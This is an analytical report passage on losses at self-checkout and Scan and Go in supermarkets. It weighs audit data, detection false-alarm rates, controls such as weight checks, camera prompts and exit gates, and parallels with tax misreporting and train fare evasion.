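The same calculation works for a single hour. An extra supervisor is worth the wage if that hour's self-checkout sales, multiplied by the loss rate and by the share of the loss the supervisor prevents, come to at least €20. A busy machine with 20 customers an hour and €25 baskets takes €500 an hour. Multiplying that €500 by the same two rates gives the loss prevented per machine, and dividing €20 by the result gives the number of busy machines the store needs to justify the extra supervisor.

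| Loss rate at the machines | Share of it the second supervisor stops | Self-checkout sales needed per hour | Busy machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44% (missed scans on video) | All | €4,550 | 9 |
| 0.44% | Half | €9,090 | 18 |
| 1% (Beck's rule of thumb) | All | €2,000 | 4 |
| 1% | Half | €4,000 | 8 |

The supermarket in the example takes about €1,560 an hour at its machines on average, enough to keep only three of them busy. A second supervisor would therefore almost never pay off except at the busiest times or in a store with a lot of theft. Some supervisors want to watch no more than six machines each, but most stores can't justify that limit by the goods it would save.

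The machines are easier to justify. The example store puts 6,560 customers a week through self-checkout, at €25 a basket. If a cashier can serve 30 customers an hour, moving them all to staffed tills would take about 219 hours and cost €4,370. One supervisor for the whole week costs €2,100, so the machines save €2,270 in wages, against losses of €720. Cashiers would be cheaper only if the machines lost more than about 1.4% of the value of goods going through them, over three times the rate in the videos. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, because cashiers lose goods too and spend part of their time waiting for customers. Retailers have roughly followed this pattern, keeping the machines in most stores and removing them from a few, often the ones with the most theft.

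It also suggests why Dollar General went further than the supermarkets. The chain had sales of $10.4 billion from more than 20,000 stores in the first quarter of its 2025 financial year, according to Retail Dive. That is about $40,000 per store per week, a tenth of the sales in the example. At $25 per basket, each store serves 1,600 customers a week, which takes a cashier about 53 hours. One staffed till can serve everybody with time to spare, so a machine saves labour only if nobody stands beside it. A small shop is effectively choosing between a cashier and an unattended machine, and the cashier may well be worth the wage.

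The calculation counts only the losses a supervisor prevents. Extra staff also shorten the waits that provoke abuse, and they may keep customers coming back. Yanliu Huang, a marketing professor at Drexel University and co-author of a 2024 study that found self-checkout can hurt customer loyalty, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that customers who feel entitled to service are less satisfied when they have to do the work themselves. Staff also do work away from the tills, such as keeping prices accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission is suing Dollar General over pricing discrepancies, and James (2026), in *Could more store associates solve Dollar General’s FTC woes?*, reported that the company would not comment directly on the lawsuit but defended its investment in labour.

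Some governments may set staffing levels for retailers. In 2025, Long Beach, California, began requiring large food stores and pharmacies to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines, and limited customers at the machines to 15 items. A store with nine machines open all day would need three supervisors instead of one. At €20 an hour, the extra two would cost €4,200 a week, far more than the example store loses at its machines. Stores can reduce this cost by opening fewer machines at quiet times, but some supermarkets in the city responded by closing all their self-checkout lanes.

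The rule's effect on losses is still unknown. A chain with stores on both sides of the city boundary could measure it by comparing how shrink changed in each group, if it separated the stores that closed their machines from those that hired more supervisors.

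## Why do spot checks miss most of the errors?

Most spot checks cover only a few items in a basket, so they usually miss the one the customer failed to scan. When five retailers checked Scan and Go customers, mostly in this way, staff found an error in 2.88% of baskets. At the grocer whose staff re-scanned whole baskets, the figure was 43.4%. The chance of missing an error when checking only a few items explains most of the gap, and staff looking in the easy places and differences between the companies probably explain the rest. The money lost is harder to estimate, but 2% to 4% of Scan and Go sales is reasonable.

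### How an audit works

A Scan and Go audit normally takes place after the customer docks the handheld scanner at a payment terminal and before they pay. Staff re-scan a few of the items in a partial audit and all of them in a full audit. If staff find an unscanned item during a partial audit, some retailers just add it to the bill, while others re-scan the whole basket. In the 2022 survey of 93 retailers by ECR Retail Loss, partial audits were the most widely used control on Scan and Go.

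Software usually decides whom to stop. The five retailers in the 2018 study audited 12% of Scan and Go trips on average, with rates ranging from 2% to 17%. Customers are more likely to be audited if they have failed an audit before, cancelled items during the trip, or taken a long time to scan a few things. Peacock's *Embracing the Evolution of Scan and Go* reports that by 2023 retailers were starting to consider the contents of the basket as well as the customer's record. Some retailers always audit a customer's first trip. Others never do, to make a good impression, but this would encourage new customers to steal if they learned of the policy.

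The retailer sets how many items to check, but staff choose which ones. Some systems help by listing the scanned items in order of price, so staff can notice if an expensive bottle in the trolley isn't near the top. Others flag several loose items with exactly the same weight, or more than three bags of carrots.

### The two sets of audits

The comparison in the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss covers a year of audits of each kind.

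| | Mostly partial audits | Full audits |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers | Five | One |
| Number of audits | 17 million | Nearly 20,000 |
| How customers were chosen | Mainly by software | At random |
| Audits that found an error | 2.88% | 43.4% |
| Implied net loss, as a share of Scan and Go sales | 0.31% | Up to 4.68% |

The net losses account for double scans. The two columns cover different sets of companies and customers chosen in different ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what partial audits miss. One chain's customers may make more mistakes than another's. But the way customers were chosen should have narrowed the gap, because software that picks out risky customers ought to find more errors than random selection does.

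Other retailers have since seen the same pattern. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkouts* summarises a session where Asda, IKEA, Metro and Waitrose described their audits. Partial audits found errors in 2% to 3% of baskets, while full audits found them in 25% to 50%.

### The odds of finding one item in fifty

Suppose a customer has 50 items, one of them unscanned, and an employee checks five at random. The chance of picking the unscanned item is 5/50, or 10%. If two items are unscanned, the chance of finding at least one is 19%. In general, if a basket holds *n* items, *m* of them unscanned, and staff check *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one unscanned item is 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

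| Unscanned items in a basket of 50 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | Over 99% |

A five-item check will probably catch a shopper who failed to scan ten items, but it will miss nine in ten of those who failed to scan one. Even a check of half the basket misses a single unscanned item half the time.

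If customers miss roughly 1.4% of items, as the full audits implied, staff who checked five random items in each basket would find a missed one in about 7% of baskets (1 − 0.986⁵), compared with 43.4% when every item was checked. The five retailers found errors in only 2.88%, about what staff would find by checking two random items per basket. The five-item figure is an example from the 2018 study, not a measured average. But few retailers would stop a customer to check only two items, so the number of items checked probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

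### What staff do to the odds

Staff rarely choose items to check at random. They tend to take what is on top, and a thief can put the unscanned goods at the bottom. Beck told Grocery Dive that in a basket of 40 or more items, staff are unlikely to find the stolen ones straight away. A yoghurt that an honest customer forgot to scan could be anywhere in the basket, so checking from the top finds it about as often as a random check would. Partial audits therefore probably miss theft more often than error, and their results make customers look more honest than they are.

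Audits are also unpopular with shoppers and difficult for staff to carry out, according to ECR Retail Loss' *How to remove friction from the Scan & Go proposition?* (2023). Shoppers who have scanned everything can feel accused when they are stopped, and staff have good reason to be quick when other customers are queuing. When Beck and Hopkins tested these systems for an earlier study, ECR Retail Loss' *Mobile Self Scanning Technologies*, they deliberately left items unscanned, and staff always accepted that it had been a mistake. At one store, staff were more concerned with getting customers through a faulty payment system than with auditing them.

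Together, these habits can easily account for the missing errors. Suppose a 50-item basket contains one unscanned item, which has a three in four chance of being in the bottom half. Staff who check five items at random have a 10% chance of finding it. If they check only three, all from the top half, the chance falls to 3%.

Spot checks can find more errors if staff target them better and check more items. In ECR Retail Loss' *Bring Your Own Device Self-Checkout*, an American grocer with 20 years' experience of self-scanning said it audited about 6% of baskets, mostly those of customers with a record of errors. Staff checked about a quarter of the items and found an error in 15% of the baskets. That is five times the 2018 rate, but this grocer's customers weren't necessarily five times as careless. A quarter of a 30-item basket is seven or eight items, and at the 1.4% rate, a random check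 of that size would find an error in about 10% of baskets.

### How much does Scan and Go lose?

Beck and Hopkins had the first large set of audits, from an international grocer, in their study of 2013 to 2015. Customers made nearly 12 million Scan and Go trips in a year, and staff audited about 1 million of them, checking an average of six items from a typical basket of 30. The checked items were worth 21 million in a currency the study does not name, to protect the company's identity. Customers had not scanned items worth nearly 850,000, or 3.97% of the value checked.

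Several news reports misread the 850,000 as a number of items, but the researchers' article for Loss Prevention Media, a trade publication, shows that it is a monetary value. For example, Sparrius (2016), in *Report Suggests Self Service Checkouts Encourage Petty Theft In Retail*, wrote that staff found nearly 850,000 unscanned items among 6 million checked, which would be 14%, but then gave the loss as 4%.

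These partial audits still produced a loss rate almost 13 times the 0.31% in the 2018 study. Much of the difference probably comes from the denominators. Beck and Hopkins divided the value of the unscanned goods by the value of the goods that staff had checked. The five retailers in 2018 reported the total value of the baskets they audited, and dividing by that treats every unchecked item as correctly scanned. Checking a fifth of a basket but dividing by the value of the whole basket understates the loss rate about fivefold.

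The 4.68% figure, by contrast, is probably too high. Full audits found errors about 15 times as often as partial ones (43.4/2.88), and multiplying 0.31% by that ratio gives 4.68%, allowing for rounding. Beck therefore almost certainly scaled up the partial figure instead of adding up what the full audits found. That assumes the average faulty basket has as large an error as the ones partial audits caught, but partial audits mostly catch the worst baskets, as the table of odds shows. The scaling implies that the average faulty basket was missing 11% of its value, while the American grocer's average error was 6%. Staff who stop after finding one unscanned item won't record the others, which lowers the estimate somewhat.

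| Evidence | Loss as a share of Scan and Go sales | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial audits at five retailers, 2018 | 0.31% | Seems to treat unchecked items as correct |
| Error rate of 1.8% per item, from the full audits | About 1% | Assumes errors don't cluster in particular baskets |
| Stores with and without Scan and Go at one retailer | About 2.2% | Very few stores |
| Partial audits of 2013 to 2015, less an allowance for double scans | About 2.8% | Staff tended to pick from the top |
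| Partial audits scaled up to the full-audit error rate | 4.68% | Assumes all faulty baskets are as bad as those caught |

The 1% and 2.8% estimates both use the 2018 finding that 23% of item errors were double scans. The 2.2% comes from a retailer whose stores with Scan and Go had shrink 14 basis points higher than its other stores. Later figures from retailers are at the high end, such as the 5% loss rate from full audits cited in ECR Retail Loss' *Scan & Go*. But a question-and-answer page by ECR Retail Loss gives 3.88% where the 2018 report has 4.68%, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number. Even 1% would be more than twice the 0.44% that customers left unscanned at fixed machines in the 2018 videos.

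ECR Retail Loss also expressed the 4.68% as 10.4 basis points of extra shrink for every 1% of Scan and Go use, about ten times Beck's rule of thumb for fixed machines. Per euro of sales, the estimate is about five times that rule, because a store that loses 4.68% of the value of 1% of its sales loses 4.68 basis points. The 10.4 and 4.68 figures agree only if the 1% refers to transactions and a Scan and Go basket is worth about 2.2 times the store's average, which is plausible because people use Scan and Go for large shops. The 2.2% in the table relies on the same assumption.

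### Finding offenders and measuring a rate

To find people who don't scan their goods, a store should audit the customers most likely to be doing it. Stores also use audits to learn how common errors are, and for that they should check customers at random, because a group chosen for being risky isn't typical of the rest.

Suppose a store has 10,000 Scan and Go customers. Full audits would find an error in the baskets of 60% of the 500 riskiest and 20% of the other 9,500, so the true rate is 22%. If staff fully audit the 500 riskiest, they will find 300 faulty baskets, compared with about 110 if they audit 500 customers at random. Targeting is nearly three times as good at finding errors, but a manager who took the 60% as the store's error rate would be badly wrong. If the staff instead do partial audits that catch one faulty basket in ten, the same 500 customers will produce a rate of 6%,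 and the manager will be wrong in the other direction. A hit rate from targeted partial audits mixes the two distortions, and nobody can separate them without random audits. (Sampling the activity of AI agents raises the same problem.)

Partial audits can measure errors if staff choose both the customers and the items at random. Checking five random items from each of 20,000 random baskets would give a good estimate of the share of items that customers miss, but not of double scans or how errors cluster. How staff choose customers and items matters more than the number of audits. With 20,000 random full audits, the 43.4% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point for that grocer. Even 17 million audits don't correct for the bias when staff look only at the top of the basket.

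A low hit rate from weak checks is weak evidence of how much is wrong. Retailers in the *Bring Your Own Device* session described a goal of having 99% of audits find nothing wrong. A chain could nearly reach that by checking one random item per basket, since about 98.6% of those checks would be clean. Participants also said that audits found fewer errors among customers scanning with their own phones than among those using the store's devices. Customers using their own phones may feel less anonymous, but the comparison is fair only if staff checked both groups in the same way.

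Beck suggested to Peacock that managers could use the error rate from random full audits to judge how well staff carry out partial ones. The benchmark has to allow for the number of items checked. Staff who re-scan five items per basket can't be expected to find errors in 40% of baskets, but if they find errors in 3% when checking five items at random would find them in 7%, they may need training or more time.

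Beck has also asked retailers whether audits are meant to recover goods or to deter people from leaving them unscanned. Audits recover very little. In the 2013 to 2015 data, a loss of 3.97% on just over 1 billion of sales would come to about 40 million, and the audits caught 850,000, or about 2% of it. If audits pay for themselves, they must do so mainly by making the other customers more careful or more honest.

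At the session with Asda and the others, most of the 60 or more retailers present had little interest in changing how they audit. That makes sense for routine full audits, which take staff time and floor space and annoy customers. Which?'s *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping* reports that re-scans are a recurring complaint among people who scan as they shop. But measuring the error rate takes far fewer audits than policing customers does. One retailer in the 2018 study had committed to fully auditing one Scan and Go customer in every 5,000. At that rate, a store with 1,000 Scan and Go trips a week would fully audit one customer every five weeks. At the average rate for ordinary audits, 12%, it would stop 120 customers a week.

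## Which controls reduce the losses, and what do they cost honest customers?

Most of the common controls seem to reduce losses at self-checkout, but none of the figures come from a trial that randomly assigned stores. On-screen prompts look like the best value, because most customers who see one correct the error themselves and a mistaken prompt delays an honest customer by only a few seconds. Weight checks and exit gates may save more money, but they also hold up honest customers.

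| Control | When it acts | Reported effect | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight checks | During scanning | Shrink 52% above stores without self-checkout; 147% above for machines with no weight check | One grocer, 2018 study |
| Camera detection of missed scans | During scanning | Losses down 9% | 2026 study |
| Personal display monitors | During scanning | Losses down 12% | 2026 study |
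| On-screen prompts | Straight after an error | Over 80% of cases end in self-correction | 2026 study |
| Exit gates | At the door | Walkaways down 28% | One retailer, 2026 study |

Companies that sell these controls have helped pay for much of the research. NCR partly funded the 2018 study and launched it with ECR's shrinkage group, according to Fuels Market News. Everseen, which sells camera detection, supported the 2022 survey of retailers. ECR Retail Loss commissioned the 2026 study, and its funders in 2020 included Checkpoint Systems and Genetec, which sell security equipment to shops. A retailer whose new gates failed also has little reason to share its results, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

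### Before the error: barcodes, menus and payment screens

The gentlest control is to make mistakes less likely. *Self-Checkout Loss* (Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 22-week project in which designers from the University of the Arts London watched customers and staff at four retailers. Some customers thought a red light above the scanner meant the till was closed. One shopper who couldn't name the variety of a loose apple said they would pick the cheapest. Shoppers and staff couldn't easily tell when a contactless payment had gone through, and some machines printed a slip that looked like a receipt when a card was declined.

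The designers proposed 20 changes. One was to show a large picture of each scanned item, so that customers could spot a wrong choice and staff could see it from a distance. Another was a light over the bagging area that would blink orange until the payment cleared and then turn green. Nobody has shown that these ideas reduce losses. The project had no money to build and test full prototypes, and the main evidence for the ideas is that retailers at a conference liked them. Some of the 18 retailers in ECR Retail Loss' walkaway survey have made similar changes, such as louder tones and a message telling customers that they haven't paid yet, but the survey doesn't report the effects.

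Better menus alone would recover little money, since look-up errors cost at most about €3 per 1,000 transactions. Barcodes and payment screens matter more. Interviewees in the 2018 ECR Retail Loss study complained of packs with several barcodes, and some admitted that their own companies failed to update product records, especially for locally sourced goods. Retailers can fix the records themselves but need suppliers to redesign the packs. Clearer design saves honest customers time and money, though it won't stop deliberate theft.

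### Weight checks, and why some shops switched them off

A machine with a weight check stops when the weight in the bagging area doesn't match the scanned items. The check can't detect goods that never reach the scale because the customer leaves them in the trolley or puts them in a bag to one side. It also can't detect grapes entered as carrots, since the weight is correct.

Outdated product weights on file are a common cause of false alarms for honest customers, according to ECR Retail Loss. If a manufacturer cuts a chocolate bar from 100 grams to 90 and nobody updates the record, the machine may stop everyone who buys it.

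The best-known evidence for weight checks comes from the third grocer in the 2018 study. It had 740 stores whose machines checked weights and 32 whose machines didn't. Shrink was 1.00% of sales with the checks and 1.63% without them, so the checks seem to have reduced it by 0.63 percentage points.

That is too large to believe, because the 32 stores lost roughly 100 basis points more than the grocer's stores without self-checkout. Under Beck's rule of thumb, a store would lose that much only if nearly every sale went through the machines. The 32 stores probably differed in other ways, such as size or neighbourhood, and Beck couldn't establish whether the groups matched. The checks may well have helped, but by much less than the comparison suggests.

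Retailers still rate weight checks highly. In the 2022 survey by ECR Retail Loss, 71% of grocers used them on fixed machines, more than used any other control, and respondents most often named them as the most effective. Beck warns that these ratings were informed opinions, not necessarily based on evaluations.

Three of the companies in the 2018 study had nevertheless turned the checks off, mainly because the alerts frustrated customers. One interviewee said the scales "caused so many interventions" that the company gave up on them. Another expected losses to rise but thought the change was worth it.

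On these figures, the supervisor's time can't explain why retailers switched off weight checks. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), which summarises the 2026 study, reports about 1,000 extra calls for help for every 10,000 extra self-checkout transactions. If every call were a weight alert that took 30 seconds to clear, the wages would come to about €170 at €20 an hour. With €25 baskets and 0.44% of the goods unscanned, the rate seen on video at two companies with weight checks switched off, the retailer would lose €1,100 on the same transactions. The checks would need to prevent only about 15% of that loss to cover the wages. Retailers who switched them off must have cared a lot about customers' patience, or had far more alerts than this.

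As a compromise, one retailer turned the checks off at peak times, and another set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction. The second retailer reported happier customers and no big increase in shrink. That is one company's account, but it fits the idea that many first alerts come from honest customers. Retailers who remove the checks entirely may find it hard to bring them back, because customers used to shopping without alerts will resent their return.

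### Cameras over the scanner

Camera systems look for items that cross the scanning area without appearing on the bill. They can catch goods that never touch the scale, and can check a weight alert before anyone calls a supervisor. Walmart had these cameras in more than 1,000 stores by 2019, some of them running Everseen's software, according to Engadget (2019). The system alerted staff, who could step in. Engadget described most of the incidents as mistakes by forgetful shoppers or tired cashiers.

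The cameras also flagged goods that customers had scanned correctly. In emails during the coronavirus pandemic, Walmart's corporate staff discussed these errors and whether to shut the system down so that workers could keep their distance from customers, according to a HuffPost report in the AI Incident Database. One employee said the experience had been poor for customers before the pandemic too, according to Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*. Walmart replied that staff could ask customers to step back a few feet.

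The technology has probably improved since then, though the main claims of improvement come from the firms selling it. Most missed-scan detection still can't catch walkaways, because a customer who scans everything and doesn't pay has done nothing unusual at the scanner, according to Convenience Store. Customers can also evade detection by hiding one product behind another, or by scanning a cheap item's barcode stuck to an expensive one. Systems that recognise the product itself could catch the swapped barcode, and 41% of grocers in the 2022 survey were testing or planning them. But a large store may stock 50,000 products, and the system has to tell similar ones apart without slowing the customer down.

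### Why nearly half the alarms can be wrong

A detector that classifies almost every customer correctly can still be wrong about many of those it flags. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 transactions include a missed scan, which is within the 1% to 4.8% range that the 2026 study found. If a camera system catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other transactions, it will flag 434 transactions, and 194 of them (45%) will have no missed scan.

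| | Missed scan | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 194 | 434 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 434 flags, only 240 (55%) are right, and the other 194 are false alarms. If a share *p* of transactions has a missed scan, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Correctly scanned transactions are so much more common that a small error rate among them can produce nearly as many flags as a high detection rate among those with a missed scan.

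The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common missed scans are. If they occurred in 1% of transactions, 29% of the same detector's flags would be right, compared with 67% if they occurred in 4.8%. Cutting false alarms raises this share more than catching more errors does. In the example, 61% of flags would be right if the detector caught every missed scan, compared with 83% if it instead reduced its wrong flags from 2% to 0.5% of the other transactions.

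A correct flag shows that an item went unscanned, but not whether the customer meant to steal it. Retailers' guesses at the share of missed scans that are deliberate range from 6% to 80%. If 80% were deliberate, 192 of the 434 flagged customers (44%) would be thieves. At 43%, the average guess for losses at fixed machines in the 2022 survey, about one in four would be. A supervisor who treated every flag as a theft would therefore be wrong more often than right, even at the highest guess. These estimates assume that the detector catches thieves as often as it catches careless shoppers, and they may be too high because thieves try to avoid detection.

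False alarms also affect many honest customers over time. If a customer shops once a week and each visit carries a 2% chance of a false flag, they have a 65% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year.

### Prompts that sound like help

For these reasons, shops increasingly show the customer a message before sending anyone over. The BBC's *Tesco shoppers mock 'VAR'-style cameras at self-checkout* reports that when Tesco's cameras detect a missed scan, the screen replays the moment with a message saying the last item "wasn't scanned properly" and asking the customer to try again. Tesco described the system as a way to help customers and make checkout quicker. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's installs cameras at self-checkouts to deter shoplifting* reports that Sainsbury's uses a similar replay with a softer message that begins "Looks like that last item didn't scan".

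The softer wording is more accurate. In the example above, Tesco's message would be false for 194 of the 434 people who saw it. An honest customer who followed it after a false alarm would scan the item again and pay twice, unless they noticed the extra line on the bill. The replay should help, since it lets customers check whether they missed a scan. Wording a prompt as help also lets a thief pay for the item without a confrontation, which protects staff.

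The self-correction figure of over 80% is hard to reconcile with the example. If only 55% of flags are right, at most 55% of flagged customers have anything to correct. For 80% of flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of honest transactions. The retailers' systems may be that accurate, or the figure may cover only real missed scans. Some honest customers may also have re-scanned goods they had already paid for, in which case the figure would include harmed customers as successes. Everseen, which sells such prompts, says its own clear over 80% of missed scans without staff.

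If the 80% success rate for prompts refers to real errors, combining prompts with a detector that catches 80% of missed scans would correct 64% of them. Missed scans cost about 18 basis points of store sales when 41% of sales go through the machines, so this would save about 12 basis points. In a store with shrink of 1.3% to 1.65% of sales, that is a 7% to 9% reduction in all losses, close to the 9% that the University of Leicester reports for missed-scan detection. The university doesn't state whether its 9% refers to all of a store's losses or only those at self-checkout. If it covers only self-checkout, the technology saves far less than the prompt figure suggests.

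Prompts also reduce the supervisor's workload. Staff already get 1,000 calls for help in 10,000 transactions, and sending them to all 434 flags would add 43%. If prompts resolved four in five flags, only 87 would need a staff member.

Some customers object to the cameras even when the message is polite. A shopper from Nottingham told the BBC that the system punished honest people, and another asked who could see the footage and whether children were in it. A Tesco worker who often watches ten machines alone was grateful for the system.

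### Seeing yourself on the screen

A personal display monitor shows customers live video of themselves as they scan, but does not detect theft or scanning errors. It is meant to remind people that a camera is there, and perhaps to make them think about what they are doing, as with the students who never cheated when they could see themselves on a monitor.

In 2018 Beck found no evidence either way on whether the monitors affected losses, and two years later Gamman and colleagues called them an ineffective deterrent, based on their visits and interviews. The 12% reduction in the 2026 study is the first published figure that supports the monitors, but it is hard to interpret. If it were a share of a store's total losses, the monitors would have saved 16 to 20 basis points, about as much as all missed scans cost, which would mean they also deterred other kinds of theft. A 12% cut in self-checkout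 losses alone is more plausible. Monitors don't slow honest customers down, though some will dislike being on screen, and the effect on losses may fade as people stop noticing the monitors.

### Gates at the door

Exit gates target walkaways. The customer pays, takes a receipt and scans its barcode to open a barrier. If a payment has failed without the customer noticing, the gate stops them before they leave, which protects an honest person from a later accusation. But the receipt shows only that somebody paid for something, so the gate also opens for a customer who scans eight items out of ten, or who buys only chewing gum and carries out a steak. A thief can also follow another customer through.

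The 28% fall in walkaways comes from one retailer, which also reported that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months, according to The Grocer. Everseen adds that cancelled receipts fell by 30% and that stock adjustments improved by an average of $4,300 a week.

The fall in walkaways can't explain the improvement in store losses. If walkaways cost 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, they cost 12 to 29 basis points of all sales in a store that makes 41% of its sales at self-checkout. Preventing 28% of them would then save 3 to 8 basis points. Everseen also reports a much higher rate, 90 walkaways per 10,000 extra transactions. At €88 each, these would cost more than 3% of what the customers spent, so the count probably includes people whom staff called back.

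The gates may have stopped other thefts, such as people pushing a full trolley past the tills without scanning anything. The retailer may also have put them in stores that had just had an unusually bad year, or made other changes at the same time. A gain of 30 to 40 basis points would more than cancel the average first-year increase after self-checkout arrives, which is 26 basis points, according to Everseen's summary. One company's before-and-after figures can't support such a large claim.

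Everyone who pays has to scan a receipt, so the gates mostly inconvenience honest customers. If between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,170 customers would otherwise walk away and the gates prevent 28% of these cases, then 1,800 to 4,200 people scan a receipt for each walkaway prevented. At €88 per walkaway, that saves the store 2 to 5 cents per scan. Five seconds of a customer's time, valued at a supervisor's wage, is worth about 3 cents. Counting only walkaways, the gates roughly break even, but customers lose the time and the store gets the savings.

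Some customers are affected much more than the average. The Isle of Wight County Press reported that a Lidl customer with shopping in one hand and a walking stick in the other couldn't scan the receipt. Lidl replied that staff were happy to help, but that only works if somebody is free. People who have bought nothing may be unable to open the gate. In The Independent's *Shoppers rage against supermarket’s scan-receipt-to-exit policy*, one Sainsbury's customer compared the receipt-scanning policy to being held hostage. A reporter for Retail Gazette's *As shoplifting soars, will self-checkout barriers become the norm?* tried a gate in south London. It opened at once, but there was no queue, and a nearby bin was overflowing with receipts that the till now printed for everyone.

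Shops sometimes impose these burdens on honest customers before they have evidence that the controls reduce losses. The Sainsbury's store in Fallowfield, Manchester, told a student journalist at Manchester Metropolitan University that its barriers were permanent and that it hoped to see over the next financial year whether they reduced its losses.

### Should shops make scanning easier or theft riskier?

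Hopkins favours making scanning easier, which fits the evidence that most incidents are mistakes. Gamman and colleagues found that frustration with slow or confusing machines gave customers an excuse to take things, so a clearer screen might prevent some thefts as well as mistakes. However, this approach lacks direct tests, and the evidence for it is mostly that customers correct errors once they know about them.

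The case for raising the risk of being caught rests on the weight-check comparison, the display monitors, the gates, and experiments in which checks stopped people from cheating when they believed the checks were real. A technology supplier interviewed in 2018 thought that companies had made a mistake by switching off weight checks, because customers no longer felt watched. His company had an interest in that view, but the comparison between the two groups of stores at the third grocer is consistent with it.

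The effect of prompts doesn't show whether catching thieves or preventing mistakes reduces losses more, because prompts both help forgetful customers and warn thieves. But detection may lose some of its effect each year, since some retailers in the 2026 study expect thieves to respond to better detection by swapping barcodes or stacking goods. Clearer screens should keep working for customers who forget a bag of potatoes at the bottom of the trolley, because they aren't trying to get around the controls. That is a good reason to fix barcodes, menus and payment screens in every store, and to limit gates to the stores with the worst losses, where they prevent the most theft for each honest customer they delay.

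## Do other unattended systems show the same pattern?

Most other unattended systems show the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies widely. Office workers did not pay for about a tenth of the bagels they took when nobody collected the money, while Americans fail to report on their tax returns more than half of the income that nobody else reports.

A cashier both watches the customer and records what the customer buys, so a shop that removes cashiers loses both. Other systems often have one without the other, so they can separate the two. An employee fills in a tax return alone, but the tax authority already has the employer's figure for the wages. A supervisor watches students in an exam hall, but no separate record shows where their answers came from. Whether there is an independent record seems to predict misuse better than whether someone is watching, though this rests mainly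 on the tax evidence.

### Income tax, with and without a second record

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), groups income by how much of it someone other than the taxpayer reports.

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax, as with wages | 1% |
| The payer reports it but withholds no tax | 6% |
| Little or no outside reporting, as with sole proprietors | 55% |

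Sole proprietors are people who run an unincorporated business alone, such as plumbers and gig workers. The rates come from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). The IRS estimated them by auditing random samples of returns for 2014 to 2016 and assuming that people's behaviour had not changed since. The agency has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, and these were still the latest official figures in mid-November 2026.

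Random selection matters in tax audits for the same reason it matters in checks of shopping baskets. The IRS chooses its ordinary audits by risk, and its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) warns that those audits find more misreporting than is typical of taxpayers as a whole.

The estimates also correct for what examiners miss. Some examiners find more than others, so the IRS estimates what its best examiner would have found in every return. For sole proprietors, this raises the estimate of missing tax from $34 billion to $80 billion a year, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors. If the examiners had in fact found everything, the 55% would fall to roughly 34%, assuming that missing tax is proportional to missing income, which is still more than five times the 6%.

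Most of sole proprietors' errors are in their own favour. GAO estimates from the audits that 28% reported their business income correctly, 65% underreported it by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% overreported it by an average of about $3,500. In the Scan and Go audits, missed scans outnumbered double scans by about three to one, and the items involved were worth nearly the same in both cases. Among sole proprietors, errors in the taxpayer's favour outnumber the others by nearly nine to one and are about four times as large.

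That looks more like intent than the grocery errors do. But a plumber who loses the note of a cash job understates income by accident, and honest taxpayers, like honest shoppers, tend to correct the errors that cost them money. The IRS lacks the data to separate evasion from mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates deliberate fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, which is 17% to 44% of the $696 billion that the IRS projects taxpayers failed to pay on time for 2022. The true share is probably lower, because GAO's range includes some hidden activity that the IRS leaves out of its total.

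Nobody watches either group fill in the form, so the lack of a witness can't explain the difference between 6% and 55%. Business income is harder to work out than interest or a pension, which might explain part of the gap. Some people may also choose to work for themselves partly because the money is easier to hide, much as the students who had claimed more wins tended to choose the web form. These two factors are unlikely to explain the whole ninefold gap.

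### Train fares: harder gates and more police

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, has used both police and new gates to fight fare evasion. Mass Transit's *BART's long fight against fare evasion is finally paying off* (2026) describes police "blitzes" at busy stations, where officers stopped everyone they caught evading fares. BART then replaced its gates with ones that are much harder to push through, finishing in September 2025.

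The main published measure of fare evasion on BART is the share of surveyed riders who say they saw someone enter or leave without paying that day. That share was 17% partway through the installation of new fare gates, down from 25% a year earlier. KALW's *BART reports sharp drop in crime, cites new fare gates* (2026) puts the drop since the new gates at 60%.

A whole platform can see one person jump a gate, so the share of passengers who witness fare evasion can be larger than the share who evade. If a share *e* of passengers evade the fare and each rider sees *n* other people, the chance of seeing at least one evader is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *n* stays the same, a fall in that chance from 25% to 17% means that *e* fell by about a third, whatever *n* is. Passenger numbers have grown, so each rider probably sees more people than before, and the real fall in evasion may be larger. Few people push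 through a gate by mistake, so nearly all of this misuse is deliberate.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall is due to the gates, because BART also made its police more visible over the same period. BART estimates that the gates bring in about $10 million a year in extra fares. A study covered in ABC7 News' *BART's fare enforcement system not increasing revenue nor making agency safer* argued that BART had overstated what evasion costs it. Turning away 100 evaders won't sell 100 tickets, because some of them will walk or stay at home. BART installed the gates station by station, so it could compare stations with and without them during the rollout, if it counted evaders at both.

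### Exams without a supervisor

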